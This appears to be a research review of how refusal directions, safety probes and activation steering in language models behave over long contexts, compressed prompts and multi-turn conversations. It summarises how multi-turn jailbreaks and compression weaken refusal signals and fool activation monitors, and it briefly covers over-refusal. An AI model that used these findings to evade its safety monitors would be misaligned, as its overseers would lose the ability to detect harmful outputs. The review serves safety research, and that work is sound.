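The study didn't measure activations, so its results can't show whether the refusal direction weakened in Grok 4 Fast or grew stronger in GPT-4.1-nano, or whether the replies changed for unrelated reasons.

Another agent experiment suggests that the length of the context matters less than its content. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* tested whether models keep following prohibitions in a system prompt. In Mistral Large 3, compliance fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16. Padding with the same number of tokens didn't reproduce the effect, and the content of the tool descriptions accounted for 62% to 100% of it. These prohibitions are rules set by a developer, though, and a model may stop following such a rule while still refusing harmful requests.

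### The refusal projection in longer inputs

All these experiments measure what models write or, for guard models, how they classify text. There is much less evidence on refusal activations. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) measured the refusal projection at the last input token of Qwen3-14B. As the reasoning text in the input grew from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, the projection fell for harmful requests but barely changed for harmless ones. That text was part of an attack, so it isn't neutral padding.

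The gap between harmful and harmless requests narrowed, which a new threshold can't fix. The harmless requests barely moved, so this isn't the uniform shift that position alone could cause. Thinning would narrow the gap because only harmful requests have a strong refusal signal to lose. A change in the meaning of the context would also narrow it, so telling the two explanations apart would require testing the same lengths with ordinary prose.

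### Compressing the context

Some systems avoid long inputs by compressing them. An encoder turns the text into a shorter series of vectors, and the language model receives these vectors in place of the original tokens. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, tested what this does to refusal. They used two kinds of encoder. An In-Context Autoencoder (ICAE) always produces the same number of vectors, while the number from an ARC-Encoder depends on the length of the text. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each model refused:

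| Model | Encoder | Original prompt | Compressed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | ICAE | 63% | 11% |
| Llama-2 7B | ICAE | 97% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | ARC | 21% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | ARC | 96% | 37% |

For the two models with ICAE, Nguyen and Lin also trained a linear probe at each layer on uncompressed prompts only, to predict refusal from the last prompt token. Harmful prompts that the model refused had clearly positive projections on the probe's direction. After compression, their projections became negative and close to those of prompts that the model answers.

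Nguyen and Lin conclude that compressing a prompt keeps its meaning but stops it from activating the model's refusal mechanism. This fits Mistral, which stopped refusing most of the prompts, but not Llama-2, which still refused 86% of them even though its projection also collapsed. At least in Llama-2, the probe must have stopped measuring refusal correctly. One possible reason is that compressed input produces activations unlike any in the probe's training data, which may have shifted its scores for harmful and harmless prompts alike.

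The prompts were short and had no padding to compete for attention, so this isn't a result about long contexts. Compression replaced every token of the request with vectors from an encoder trained to preserve content, and the model can't recover anything the encoder left out. Adding neutral text, by contrast, keeps all the original tokens in the input. If the request comes first, their activations also stay the same, and later tokens can in principle still attend to them.

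The loss is at least partly reversible. Nguyen and Lin encoded each prompt twice, once unchanged and once with an added remark that the prompt violates the AI's safety guidelines. They averaged the differences between the two encodings and added a multiple of the result to the compressed vectors, mainly to those that a small classifier rated as unsafe. At the highest strength, Mistral v0.2 refused 81% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, compared with 20% after compression alone and 63% for the original prompts. The model can therefore still refuse when it receives compressed input, but this doesn't establish that the method restored the lost signal, because the added vector may simply act like the remark.

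In most systems of this kind, the encoder compresses only a long document, and the user's request reaches the model as ordinary tokens. Nguyen and Lin compressed the whole request as a stress test, so the refusal rates they measured don't apply to the usual setup.

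## How refusal readings change over the turns of a conversation

Neutral padding makes a context longer without changing what the user wants. In a real conversation, each turn also adds content, and the model's own replies become part of its input. Only a few studies have followed readings of refusal or harmfulness under these conditions. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich et al., 2025) and *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) used adversarial conversations, in which a user tries over several turns to get something the model would refuse if asked directly. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim et al., 2026) placed one harmless turn before a harmful request.

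| Study | Models | Layer | Tokens read | Source of the direction or classifier | Test of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Llama-3 8B and a hardened version of it | 31 and 20 | All tokens of the final reply | Single-turn exchanges | Reading |
| Kwon and colleagues | Llama-3.1 8B | Average over all layers | Last token before the reply | Single harmful prompts, refused and answered | Reading |
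| Husieva and Alvarez | Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma-2 9B | Eight layers per model | Last token of the user's message, and the marker that closes it | Single requests and later turns | Geometry, and reading without a fixed threshold |

None of the three tested steering at a later turn, so stable effect remains untested here.

### The same reply with more history

Bullwinkel and colleagues took the final, harmful reply from each of five successful adversarial conversations. They gave each reply to the model with only the last user message before it, then with the last two turns, and so on up to the full conversation. The words of the reply stayed the same, so any change in their activations had to come from the conversation history.

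They trained small nonlinear classifiers on activations from single-turn exchanges to label each token of a reply as harmful or harmless. Accuracy on held-out tokens was 99.7% for Llama-3 8B and 99.9% for the hardened version. They seem to have split individual tokens at random between the training and test sets, so tokens from one reply could be in both, which would inflate these figures.

As the conversation history grew, the classifiers tended to label fewer reply tokens as harmful. The sharpest drop usually came with the first added turn, although one of the five conversations didn't follow this pattern. With the full conversation included, the reply lay closer to the harmless examples than to the harmful ones.

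The hardened model was trained with circuit breakers, a method that pushes its activations on harmful text away from those of the original model. In earlier tests, this training had cut the average success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8%. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that automated multi-turn attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time against the hardened model and 64.2% of the time against the original. A defence based on activations from single-turn exchanges therefore worked poorly in conversations.

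Putting the whole conversation history into one user message gave nearly identical readings, so the boundaries between turns hardly mattered. Replacing the history with a direct harmful request consistently raised the share of tokens labelled harmful. Hiding the model's earlier replies raised that share in some conversations and made little difference in others. In these five conversations, the readings depended on what the history contained, not on how many turns it had.

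The study lacks a comparison set of harmless conversations of the same length. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) found that activations also drift in ordinary harmless conversations. The classifiers might therefore label almost anything as harmless after a few turns. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers may respond to some difference between the training data and the conversations other than harmfulness. A monitor would miss the harmful reply either way, but the remedy would depend on the cause.

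### One harmless turn before the request

Kwon and colleagues tested a much milder change. Their system steers a reply only when a gate detects a refusal signal. At each layer, the gate takes the cosine between the activation at the last token before the reply and that layer's refusal direction. It then averages the cosines over all layers and fires if the average is above zero. The directions come from comparing harmful prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts that it answered, which reduces the influence of harmful topics.

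The gate fired on 93.0% of 200 harmful prompts when each stood alone. When a harmless question on a related topic and the model's answer came before the request, it fired on 89.5%, seven fewer prompts. The rate fell from 94% to 88% in one of the two prompt collections and from 92% to 91% in the other. The gate may have stopped firing on some prompts and started firing on others, so it is hard to tell from the totals whether the drop is more than chance.

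This is a proper test of whether the reading stays stable, but it covers only two turns and counts only harmful requests that the gate missed. Kwon and colleagues didn't check whether the gate also fires more often on harmless requests after a harmless turn.

Their separate tests of the threshold show how much a small shift could matter. If a long conversation lowered every score by 0.1, the effect would be the same as raising the threshold by 0.1, which they did try. The table restates their results in this way. (The prompts are a different mix, so the first row doesn't match the 93.0% above.)

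| Drop in every score | Harmful prompts caught, Llama-3.1 8B | Harmful prompts caught, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| 0.1 | 67.4% | 59.3% |
| 0.2 | 56.3% | 1.0% |

Lowering every score by 0.2 would make the gate almost useless in Qwen, even if the refusal direction stayed the same. Nobody seems to have measured how much these scores change after fifty turns.

### A falling projection and a rotated direction

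When the refusal projection falls over a conversation, it is tempting to conclude that the direction has rotated, meaning that the model now represents refusal along a different line. The projection alone can't show this. Take a model with two-dimensional activations, where the refusal direction from short prompts is (1, 0), and consider three things that might happen late in a conversation:

| Situation | Mean of refused prompts | Mean of answered prompts | Projections on the old direction | Refitted direction |
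|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | 3 and 1 | (1, 0) |
| Every activation shifts | (1.5, 1) | (−0.5, 1) | 1.5 and −0.5 | (1, 0) |
| The refusal signal weakens | (1.5, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.5 and 1 | (1, 0) |
| The direction rotates | (1.5, 3) | (1, 1) | 1.5 and 1 | (0.24, 0.97) |

In all three late situations, the average projection of refused prompts falls from 3 to 1.5. Measuring answered prompts as well identifies the uniform shift, because their projection falls by the same amount. It doesn't separate a weaker signal from a rotation, since in both cases the average projections onto the old direction are 1.5 for refused prompts and 1 for answered prompts. Only refitting the direction separates these two, because the refitted direction is the same as before if the signal has weakened and 76 degrees away if the direction has rotated.

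This distinction affects whether a new probe could repair a monitor. After the rotation, the two means are about as far apart as they were in short prompts, so a new probe could work as well as the old one did. If the signal has weakened, the means are only 0.5 apart, and a new probe at the same token and layer would have little difference to detect.

A low projection may also be correct. In a successful adversarial conversation, the model is about to answer, so a direction that measures refusal should give a low reading. A conversation that ends in a refusal is a better test, because a low projection there would mean the reading has failed.

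Activations can rotate while the refusal direction stays fixed. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) averages activations at the first token of each answer, separately for refusals and other answers, and uses the two averages to define a plane. It then calculates how activations rotate within that plane from one answer to the next. Since the plane is the same at every turn, the method can't show whether the refusal direction has moved.

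### Refitting at later turns

Husieva and Alvarez appear to be the only researchers who have refitted a safety direction at later turns, and they did so mainly for harmfulness. They fitted it at the last token of the user's message in three ways:

- on harmful and harmless requests alone
- on the same requests after a number of harmless filler turns
- on the final turns of adversarial conversations and of harmless dialogues

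The version with filler turns controls for conversation depth. Training used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. The test used 50 of each from another collection, chosen to differ from the training requests.

The directions from final turns separated harmful from harmless conversations best, and their AUROC rose from early to late turns. Those from single requests and from requests after filler were less consistent, especially in early layers. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that the model's activations separate harmful from harmless more clearly as an adversarial conversation goes on, so these attacks don't work by hiding harm from the model.

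This seems to contradict Bullwinkel and colleagues, who found that harmful replies look more harmless as the history grows. They applied an existing single-turn classifier to the reply, while Husieva and Alvarez got their best results from a new direction measured at the request. Both findings can hold if the activations still contain the information in a form that the single-turn classifier misses.

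Some of the rise in AUROC comes from the experimental design. A direction fitted on final turns should do best on late turns. Husieva and Alvarez also suggest that late messages may be more explicit. The final-turn contrast compares adversarial conversations with ordinary dialogues, so the direction can pick up the style of an attack as well as its harmfulness. That would explain why directions from three types of attack had only low to moderate cosine similarity with one another and generally worked best on the type they came from.

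For a long conversation, the most useful comparison would be between the refusal direction computed from single requests and the one computed from the same requests after harmless filler. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that later representations are often misaligned with single-turn ones, but they don't single out the cosine between these two directions in their discussion. The resampling check in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* provides a baseline, with an average cosine of 0.96 and a minimum of 0.90. With the same requests and similar sample sizes, a cosine well below 0.90 would point to a real change.

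The evidence on refusal itself is thinner. Husieva and Alvarez fitted a direction that they treat as a proxy for refusal by contrasting successful and failed attacks at the marker that closes the user's message. It separated these two groups less consistently than the harmfulness directions separated theirs, and it was only weakly aligned with those directions. It was fitted only on final turns, using labels for how the whole conversation ended, so it can't show how refusal changes from one turn to the next. No published study seems to have refitted a true refusal direction at each turn.

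*When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study of personas, comes closer to a full series of measurements across turns. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters played 30 written characters over 15 turns, and the researchers found the ten dimensions that best distinguished the characters at the last token before each reply. The share of the activations' squared length within these dimensions varied by at most 0.7 percentage points over the conversation, but in two of the three models, the AUC for telling the characters apart within them changed by more than 0.03, the limit the researchers had set in advance. So a subspace's share of the squared length can stay nearly constant while readings taken from the subspace change. The researchers fitted the ten dimensions on all turns together, so the study doesn't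 show whether a fit on the first turn would match a fit on the fifteenth.

### Gradual and abrupt change

*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama-3 8B the refusal projection fell almost to zero at the first turn of adversarial conversations and changed little afterwards. The number of turns can hardly explain a drop that early.

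Some behavioural evidence also points to early change. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested models in 4,000 three-turn conversations with users who said they intended to treat themselves. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe answer, 1,565 (53.7%) produced an unsafe one at the second turn. Another 224 first failed at the third turn, which is 17% of those that were still safe after the second. The conversations most likely to fail may have failed first, so the lower rate at the third turn doesn't show that models become more resistant.

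Of 2,521 conversations with an unsafe answer at the second turn, 495 returned to a safe answer at the third. A monitor that reads only the final turn would miss the earlier failure in those cases.

An exploratory study of 26 dialogues with Llama-3.1 70B found a later break, most often around turn 10, but the break was in following instructions, not in refusal. In 14 of the dialogues, for example, the instruction was never to use contractions. The model eventually broke its instructions in 21 dialogues, and in 20 of these the change looked sharp. But the study recorded activations only at every fifth turn, so a change that took four turns would also look sharp. The model eventually failed in all 12 dialogues about safety, which left no successful ones for comparison.

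A model's behaviour can also change abruptly while its activations change gradually. Suppose that the refusal projection starts at 3.0 and falls by 0.2 per turn, and that the model refuses whenever it is above 1.1. The projection is 1.2 after nine turns and 1.0 after ten, so the model refuses nine times and then complies. A monitor that tracked the projection could detect the decline before the model complied, but one that tracked only the replies could not.

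Averaging across conversations can make abrupt changes look gradual. If the refusal reading drops suddenly in each of ten conversations, at turn 1 in the first, turn 2 in the second and so on, the average falls in a straight line. Distinguishing gradual drift from sudden jumps therefore requires readings at every turn of individual conversations.

### Depth, content and framing

Most of the evidence so far points to content and framing rather than the number of turns. In *TAF-MED*, the failure rate at the second turn ranged from 21.5% to 79.9% depending on the type of follow-up question. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that safety declined when a harmful goal came up repeatedly over a long conversation. It interprets this as an effect of persistence rather than turn count alone, but its experiments don't establish the mechanism.

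*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how often eight models refused harmful agent tasks after a single exchange and at the end of a multi-turn run. The rates differed by 6.3 percentage points on average, and the multi-turn rate was higher in four models and lower in the other four. The comparison is rough because the two evaluations were built independently, but it shows no general decline, which is some evidence that depth by itself does not weaken refusal.

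Refusals can increase over a conversation. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 30 scenarios, such as a magical world or a translation exercise, each with 20 requests that were harmless within the scenario. DeepSeek-R1 answered 70% of requests in full over the first five turns and 56% over all 20, which implies about 51% for turns 6 to 20. The corresponding figures for Qwen2-VL were just under 40% over the first five turns and 27% over all 20.

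However, the models received at most their four latest replies, so the history stopped growing at turn 5. The scenario description, which made the requests harmless, came only at the first turn, so later refusals may reflect its loss. Removing the earlier replies as well generally lowered compliance further, which is consistent with this. Yuan and colleagues looked only at replies, so it isn't known whether the refusal projection rose too.

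The best evidence that growing context affects refusal comes from agents that process images and text. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that these models almost never failed to refuse when they called no tools, but that failures rose steadily with one, two, and three or more tool outputs in the context. The paper attributes this rise to dilution of the original request. Part of the pattern may be selection, because a model that refuses immediately has no reason to call a tool. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, repeating the original request and image reduced failures even though it made the context longer. Context length therefore seems to matter only insofar as it makes the request less prominent.

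Framing can change the refusal projection even without a long conversation history. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared harmful requests in plain chat with harmful requests in a context that offered tools, and found a lower projection with tools. The prompts with tools were also worded differently, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the wording. When the researchers restored the projection to its plain-chat level, the model still made some unsafe tool calls. They conclude that the refusal direction only partly explains whether the model acts on a harmful request.

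## Whether a direction keeps its meaning and its effect later in a conversation

A refusal monitor is reliable only if a high reading means the same thing at turn 20 as it does in a one-line prompt. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether this holds for factuality and ethics, and their probe swapped true and false answers after the conversation about chakras. They didn't test refusal, but they kept the direction fixed while the conversation changed, which few refusal studies have done.

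### A probe for true and false answers

Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and used yes/no questions. A language model wrote the questions and then rewrote each so that the opposite answer was true. The researchers removed ambiguous questions by hand. Because "yes" and "no" were correct equally often, a probe couldn't succeed just by telling the two words apart.

Some questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through space. Others concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as whether the model experiences qualia (subjective experiences). The researchers trained the probe only on generic questions.

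For each question, they gave the model both answers in turn, as though it had already replied, and recorded the activation at the "Yes" or "No" token. This shows how the model represents even an answer that it would not give itself. They summarised the probe's readings in a margin:

margin = sum over all questions of [φ(correct answer) − φ(wrong answer)]

Here φ is the probe's score before σ maps it into the range from 0 to 1. If the correct answer to a question scores 2 and the wrong one scores −2, the question adds 4 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 1.5, the question adds −2.5, and the probe ranks the wrong answer higher. Token position alone could lower both scores by the same amount, but that would leave the margin unchanged, so such a shift can't make the margin negative.

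The first version of the probe failed when the user announced that it was opposite day and two examples of reversed answers followed. After these three turns, the probe rated false answers to generic questions as more factual than true ones. A similar probe for ethical answers also reversed. Gemma was following the opposite-day premise and answered only 11.8% of the general factual questions correctly, so the probe may have learned which answer the model treated as appropriate at that point in the conversation.

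To separate facts from appropriate answers, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day versions of the questions to the probe's training data but still labelled the answers by the facts. Gemma normally tends to answer "No" when asked whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and "Yes" on opposite day, but "No" is labelled "factual" both times. A probe that only tracked the model's preferred answer would get the opposite-day examples wrong. The later experiments used this stricter probe and tested only factuality, so the evidence on ethics is limited to opposite day.

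### Reversal on the topic of the conversation

The researchers then replayed two existing conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras, energy centres in some Indian traditions, and ends up describing itself as a god. The table shows how often Gemma answered questions correctly after each text:

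| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not reported | Not reported | 0% |

The probe's readings followed a similar pattern. In both conversations, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions on the conversation's topic became negative. This reversal appeared in the first layers where the probe reliably detected factuality, about a third of the way through the network, and persisted through the later layers.

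The probe's errors therefore matched the model's own. After the chakras conversation, Gemma got every question about chakras wrong, and the probe rated the wrong answers as more factual. Its ratings were still a fair indication of what the model would answer. Training on opposite day had not prevented these errors, perhaps because it teaches the probe only one way a model's answers can depart from the facts.

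The model changed where it placed particular statements along the direction, but the direction itself doesn't seem to have rotated. If it had, the probe would also have misread generic facts, since it read them at the same token after the same conversation.

Part of this stability comes from how the researchers chose the layer. They picked the one where the probe did best on generic questions, and included the two conversations in that comparison. Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that uses no labels and looks for a direction that gives consistent readings for yes/no questions, was less stable. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified at least 90% of generic questions correctly in an empty context. After a long conversation, many of these runs did worse than chance even on generic questions.

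The consciousness conversation also moved the readings for all answers, true and false, somewhat towards the false side. The margin does not show this shift, but a monitor with a fixed threshold would have to account for both the shift and the reversal.

Larger models changed more. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a similar but weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter one hardly changed. Lampinen and colleagues can't tell whether size is the cause or whether the small model makes less use of its context. They reproduced the opposite-day result in Qwen3 14B, but could not extend the replication to the consciousness questions because the model answered only 52.2% of them correctly to begin with, about the same as guessing.

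### Playing a role

When the researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write the replies, its readings changed in much the same way as in the replay, which used replies Gemma had not written.

The changes could also reverse quickly. In one script, two language models argue about whether they are conscious, and Gemma's readings swung back and forth as it took each side. In another test, the researchers added a turn to the chakras conversation. The user reveals that the conversation was an evaluation and asks for a review, and the model criticises its earlier replies. This moved the readings on chakras a long way back towards the facts, though the margin didn't become positive again.

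Stories changed the readings much less than the conversations did. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun left them nearly unchanged. They changed more with a story about a language model that becomes conscious and has the same name as the model under test.

Lampinen and colleagues think that the model's representations adapt to whatever role it is playing. The argument script is the best evidence for this, because a lasting change in what the model represents as true would not reverse with every message. The stories are weaker evidence because they differ from the conversations in format as well as in how openly fictional they are. A story is one long reply to a single request, while in the conversations the model makes the claims in its own voice over several turns.

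They also note that they used few conversations and concepts and have not found the mechanism. They add that asking the question might itself change the model's role, and that the results can't show that the representation causes the answer, because the probe reads an answer already in the text.

The factuality results may also not apply to refusal, because whether a model refuses can change with its role, unlike whether an answer is true. If a role leads the model to comply, a low refusal reading is correct. Harmfulness is more like factuality, because a request for bomb-making instructions stays harmful whatever role the model is playing. If harmfulness readings can reverse in the same way, a harmfulness probe would miss such a request. The study therefore gives more reason to doubt harmfulness probes than refusal probes, though only by analogy.

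### Information that the model keeps but doesn't use

A probe and a model's answer can also disagree in the opposite way. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations in which a user changes a preference. In its 1,200 dialogues about meals, music and learning styles, a user might first prefer visual material and later prefer reading. The model has to name the current preference at the end, and a common error was to give an old one.

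Long contexts alone did not cause these errors. In a simpler test, models had to track a variable whose value changed up to 64 times. GPT-4o and models with about 70 billion parameters made mistakes at 64 changes, but they answered every prompt of the same length correctly when the value never changed. Newer models also fail when the history is complicated enough. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state correctly when given logs of 2,048 operations, and all 40 when given only the final state.

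Guo and colleagues trained a linear probe to choose among 21 possible preferences, using the final layer's activation at the point where the model answers. When the model wrongly gave an old preference, the probe still gave the current one an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen2.5 7B and 82.2% in Llama-3.1 8B. With randomly shuffled labels, the averages were between 3.2% and 6.4%, close to the 4.8% expected by chance. After adjustment for prompt length, the probabilities were only about 7% lower on these errors than on correct answers.

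A model's next-word prediction is itself nearly a linear reading of the final layer, so two linear readings of the same activation gave different preferences, one current and one old. In Qwen, the attention heads partly explain this. Of the attention that went to the old and current values, the share on old values was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model made an error than when it answered correctly.

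This result is compatible with that of Lampinen and colleagues, whose probe went wrong along with the model. One difference is that Guo and colleagues trained and tested their probe on separate dialogues of the same kind, while Lampinen and colleagues trained theirs on short prompts and applied it after a conversation. Guo and colleagues' result shows that the information is still present and that a probe trained in that setting can recover it. The harmfulness findings of Bullwinkel and colleagues and of Husieva and Alvarez are compatible in the same way.

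The failures also differ in kind. A model that gives an outdated preference has picked the wrong value from several in the text. In some of the dialogues, the old value came up again near the question, which could look like a renewed preference, and Qwen then gave an old value in 75.5% to 94.5% of cases. In the chakras conversation, by contrast, everything the model had said supported the false answers. Nobody has trained a new factuality probe on answers about chakras given late in that conversation, so it isn't known whether a probe could still detect the correct answers there.

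The same uncertainty applies to refusal monitors. Training a new probe on long conversations may not help if the model has come to represent a harmful request as acceptable within its role.

### The same push at different points

Lampinen and colleagues also tested steering with a new direction, fitted at the token before the answer to predict whether the answer to a generic question should be "yes" or "no". In an empty context, pushing activations along this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras, but after the chakras conversation it made "no" more likely. In the consciousness conversation, the effect stayed roughly the same from beginning to end.

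A short calculation shows how a fixed vector can change its effect. Let L be the log-odds of answering "yes". A small push αr changes L by about

ΔL = α(g·r)

where g is the gradient, the vector that gives the rate at which L changes with each entry of the activation. The vector r stays the same, but g depends on what the later layers do with the activation, and they also attend to the rest of the conversation. With r = (1, 0) and g = (2, 1), the push raises L by 2α. If the conversation changes g to (−1, 3), the same push lowers L by α. A stable effect therefore requires g·r to keep its sign and roughly its size, and a probe can't check this because it measures h·r.

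The experiment is limited because it covers two conversations, and the effect reversed in only one of them. It also steers a different direction from the factuality probe's, and at a different token. Still, it shows that a direction can work as expected in a short prompt and in one long conversation but have the opposite effect in another.

### Steering over 10 and 20 turns

Several studies from October and November 2026 followed steering over more turns. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, steered Qwen3 8B towards five topics, such as islands or textures, throughout conversations of 20 turns. They ran 30 conversations per method and had another model judge whether each reply was on topic and fluent. The table compares averages for the first three and last three turns:

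| Method | On topic | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance steering | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| Linear-AcT | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| Difference of means | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |

The difference of means is the usual way to find a refusal direction, but it did badly here. Its effect on the topic didn't fade, and half of the replies were still on topic at the end, but by then the text had broken down into repetition. With the system prompt, the replies were fluent but gradually lost the topic.

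Steered tokens may affect one another through attention. If a head puts a share s of its attention on steered tokens, it passes on roughly s times the shift in their value vectors. In the first reply, much of the earlier text is the user's unsteered message, so s is fairly small. After 19 replies, steered tokens make up most of the context, so each new token gets the shift by direct addition and again, almost in full, through attention. This would explain why a strength that works at turn 1 is too high at turn 20, though Xenos and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

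Their own method (CCS) tries to remove everything from the vector that isn't specific to the topic. It starts from the difference between the mean activation for the target topic, μₜ, and the average of the means for all topics, μ:

v = P(μₜ − μ)

P keeps only the part of this difference that lies along a limited number of directions in which activations vary a lot for the target topic and little for other topics. In a separate test, Xenos and colleagues took about 90% of the training examples from a single unrelated subject. The unfiltered vector then had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the direction for that subject and lost 46% of its steering score, compared with 0.07 and 12% for the filtered vector.

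This matters for refusal because the harmful and harmless prompts used to find most refusal directions also differ in topic and style. Filtering might therefore make refusal steering more stable over many turns, but nobody seems to have tried it. The 20-turn test also doesn't prove that the filtering caused the improvement. The researchers chose each method's strength based on the first reply, and even in the first three turns, only 65% of replies steered with the difference of means were fluent. A fairer comparison would start from equally fluent replies.

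Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) steered values instead of topics in *Model vs. User*. In ten-turn conversations, they pushed three models towards one side of a trade-off, such as universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) versus power. Another model played a user who pushed in the same or the opposite direction. After each turn, they measured the result with a linear probe, running the conversation through the model again without steering so that the added vector could not affect the score directly.

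The clearest contrast comes from conversations in which both sides pushed towards power. The numbers below show how far the gap between the two probe scores moved from the first turn to the last, in standard deviations of the scores in the training data. A positive number means a drift back towards universalism:

| Steering method | Qwen3 14B | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.41 | 1.15 | 0.94 |
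| Difference of means | −0.98 | −0.13 | −0.44 |

With a system prompt, all three models drifted back towards universalism, which they favoured on average without steering. With activation steering, they moved further towards power. But steering in some directions made the conversations incoherent, much as in the 20-turn test.

The measurement is less certain here because Liscio and colleagues trained the probe on short labelled texts and used it unchanged for all ten turns. In Qwen, the probe's score for universalism against power drifted by 0.97 even when nobody steered either side. That could be a real change in the values the model expressed or a change in how the probe scores longer conversations.

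### Steering that depends on a reading

Some methods calculate a new edit for each token. *DIAL* (2026) trains a small adapter that uses the instruction and the model's recent activations to calculate the direction and distance to move the current activation. An activation that already lies far enough in the desired direction is left unchanged. The adapter is trained only on single-turn replies.

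In a test, Gemma-2 9B received ten unrelated requests in one conversation while the adapter steered every token towards one of 100 concepts. Two judge models rated how strongly each reply expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. The average rating fell from 1.55 at the first turn to 1.13 at the second and 0.69 at the tenth. Over turns 2 to 10, it was 0.65 lower than when the adapter steered the same requests alone, so the conversation caused the drop. The effect of an instruction given only in the first message faded more, with the rating falling from 1.44 to about the level without steering.

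This pattern differs from that of a fixed vector, which kept its effect on the topic but damaged the text. A likely reason is that the adapter's edit depends on the activations, while a fixed vector stays the same whatever they are. If a conversation changes the activations in ways that didn't occur in training, the adapter may apply the wrong edit or none at all. The same weakness would affect systems like that of Kwon and colleagues, which steer towards refusal only when a gate detects a refusal signal.

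Training on longer contexts largely solved the problem. The researchers put one to four unrelated turns, each 200 to 700 tokens long, before half of the training requests and changed nothing else. An overall score for concept, relevance and fluency stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns, compared with 0.75 for the original adapter at turn 10. Training took about three times as long. Because the added turns were unrelated to the requests, the adapter mostly needed training with earlier text of any kind. This is also encouraging for monitors, though ten turns on neutral topics are a much easier test than a conversation designed to mislead the model.

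### A short push or a constant one

Steering can also stay effective throughout a single long answer. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, steered Qwen3 1.7B to doubt its own reasoning less by adding a vector only at paragraph breaks, which are about 3% to 5% of the tokens. This reduced the share of the 31st to 50th paragraphs that began with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait", from 47% to zero, while a random vector of the same length had almost no effect. The effect was as strong in these paragraphs as in the first ones. But the answers were at most 6,144 tokens long, and only the longest ones reached a 31st paragraph.

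Vitenko also checked whether the edits build up. For 789 steered answers, the model processed the same words twice, once with the edits and once without. The probabilities of tokens right after an edit changed greatly. For all other tokens, the typical change was zero, and 99.1% of the probabilities stayed within about 20% of their original value. Steering so few tokens keeps the share s small, which may be why this method avoided the breakdown that Xenos and colleagues saw.

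In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) went further. They added a vector at the last token of the prompt, and in some tests at the next few tokens, then let the model continue without steering. This is the only one of these recent tests to include refusal. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, steering OLMo 3 7B for a few tokens kept most of the safety gain from steering the whole reply and lowered general knowledge scores less. In one example, the model was asked how to make a synthetic opioid. Steering at a single token made it begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering.

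The strength has to make up for the short duration. Zhu and Zhu work out how hard one token must be pushed to have about the same effect on an attention head as a weaker push at many tokens:

β = λ × (total attention weight on all steered tokens) / (attention weight on the one token)

Here λ is the strength at each of the many tokens and β is the strength at the single token. If 128 tokens get equal attention and λ is 0.1, β has to be 12.8. The formula leaves out changes in the attention weights and in the words the model writes next.

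Zhu and Zhu offer two explanations for the lasting effect of the push. It may change an internal state that guides the rest of the reply, or it may change the first few words, which then guide the rest. Their experiments don't separate the two, but the change in words probably matters most. Vitenko tested this for a different model and behaviour, and found that the edits had almost no effect on later tokens when the words were held fixed. For refusal, the second explanation also fits the earlier finding that safety training acts mainly on the opening words of a reply. However, Zhu and Zhu could also influence the format of a final answer that came after a long stretch of reasoning, which an opening word like "Sorry" can't explain.

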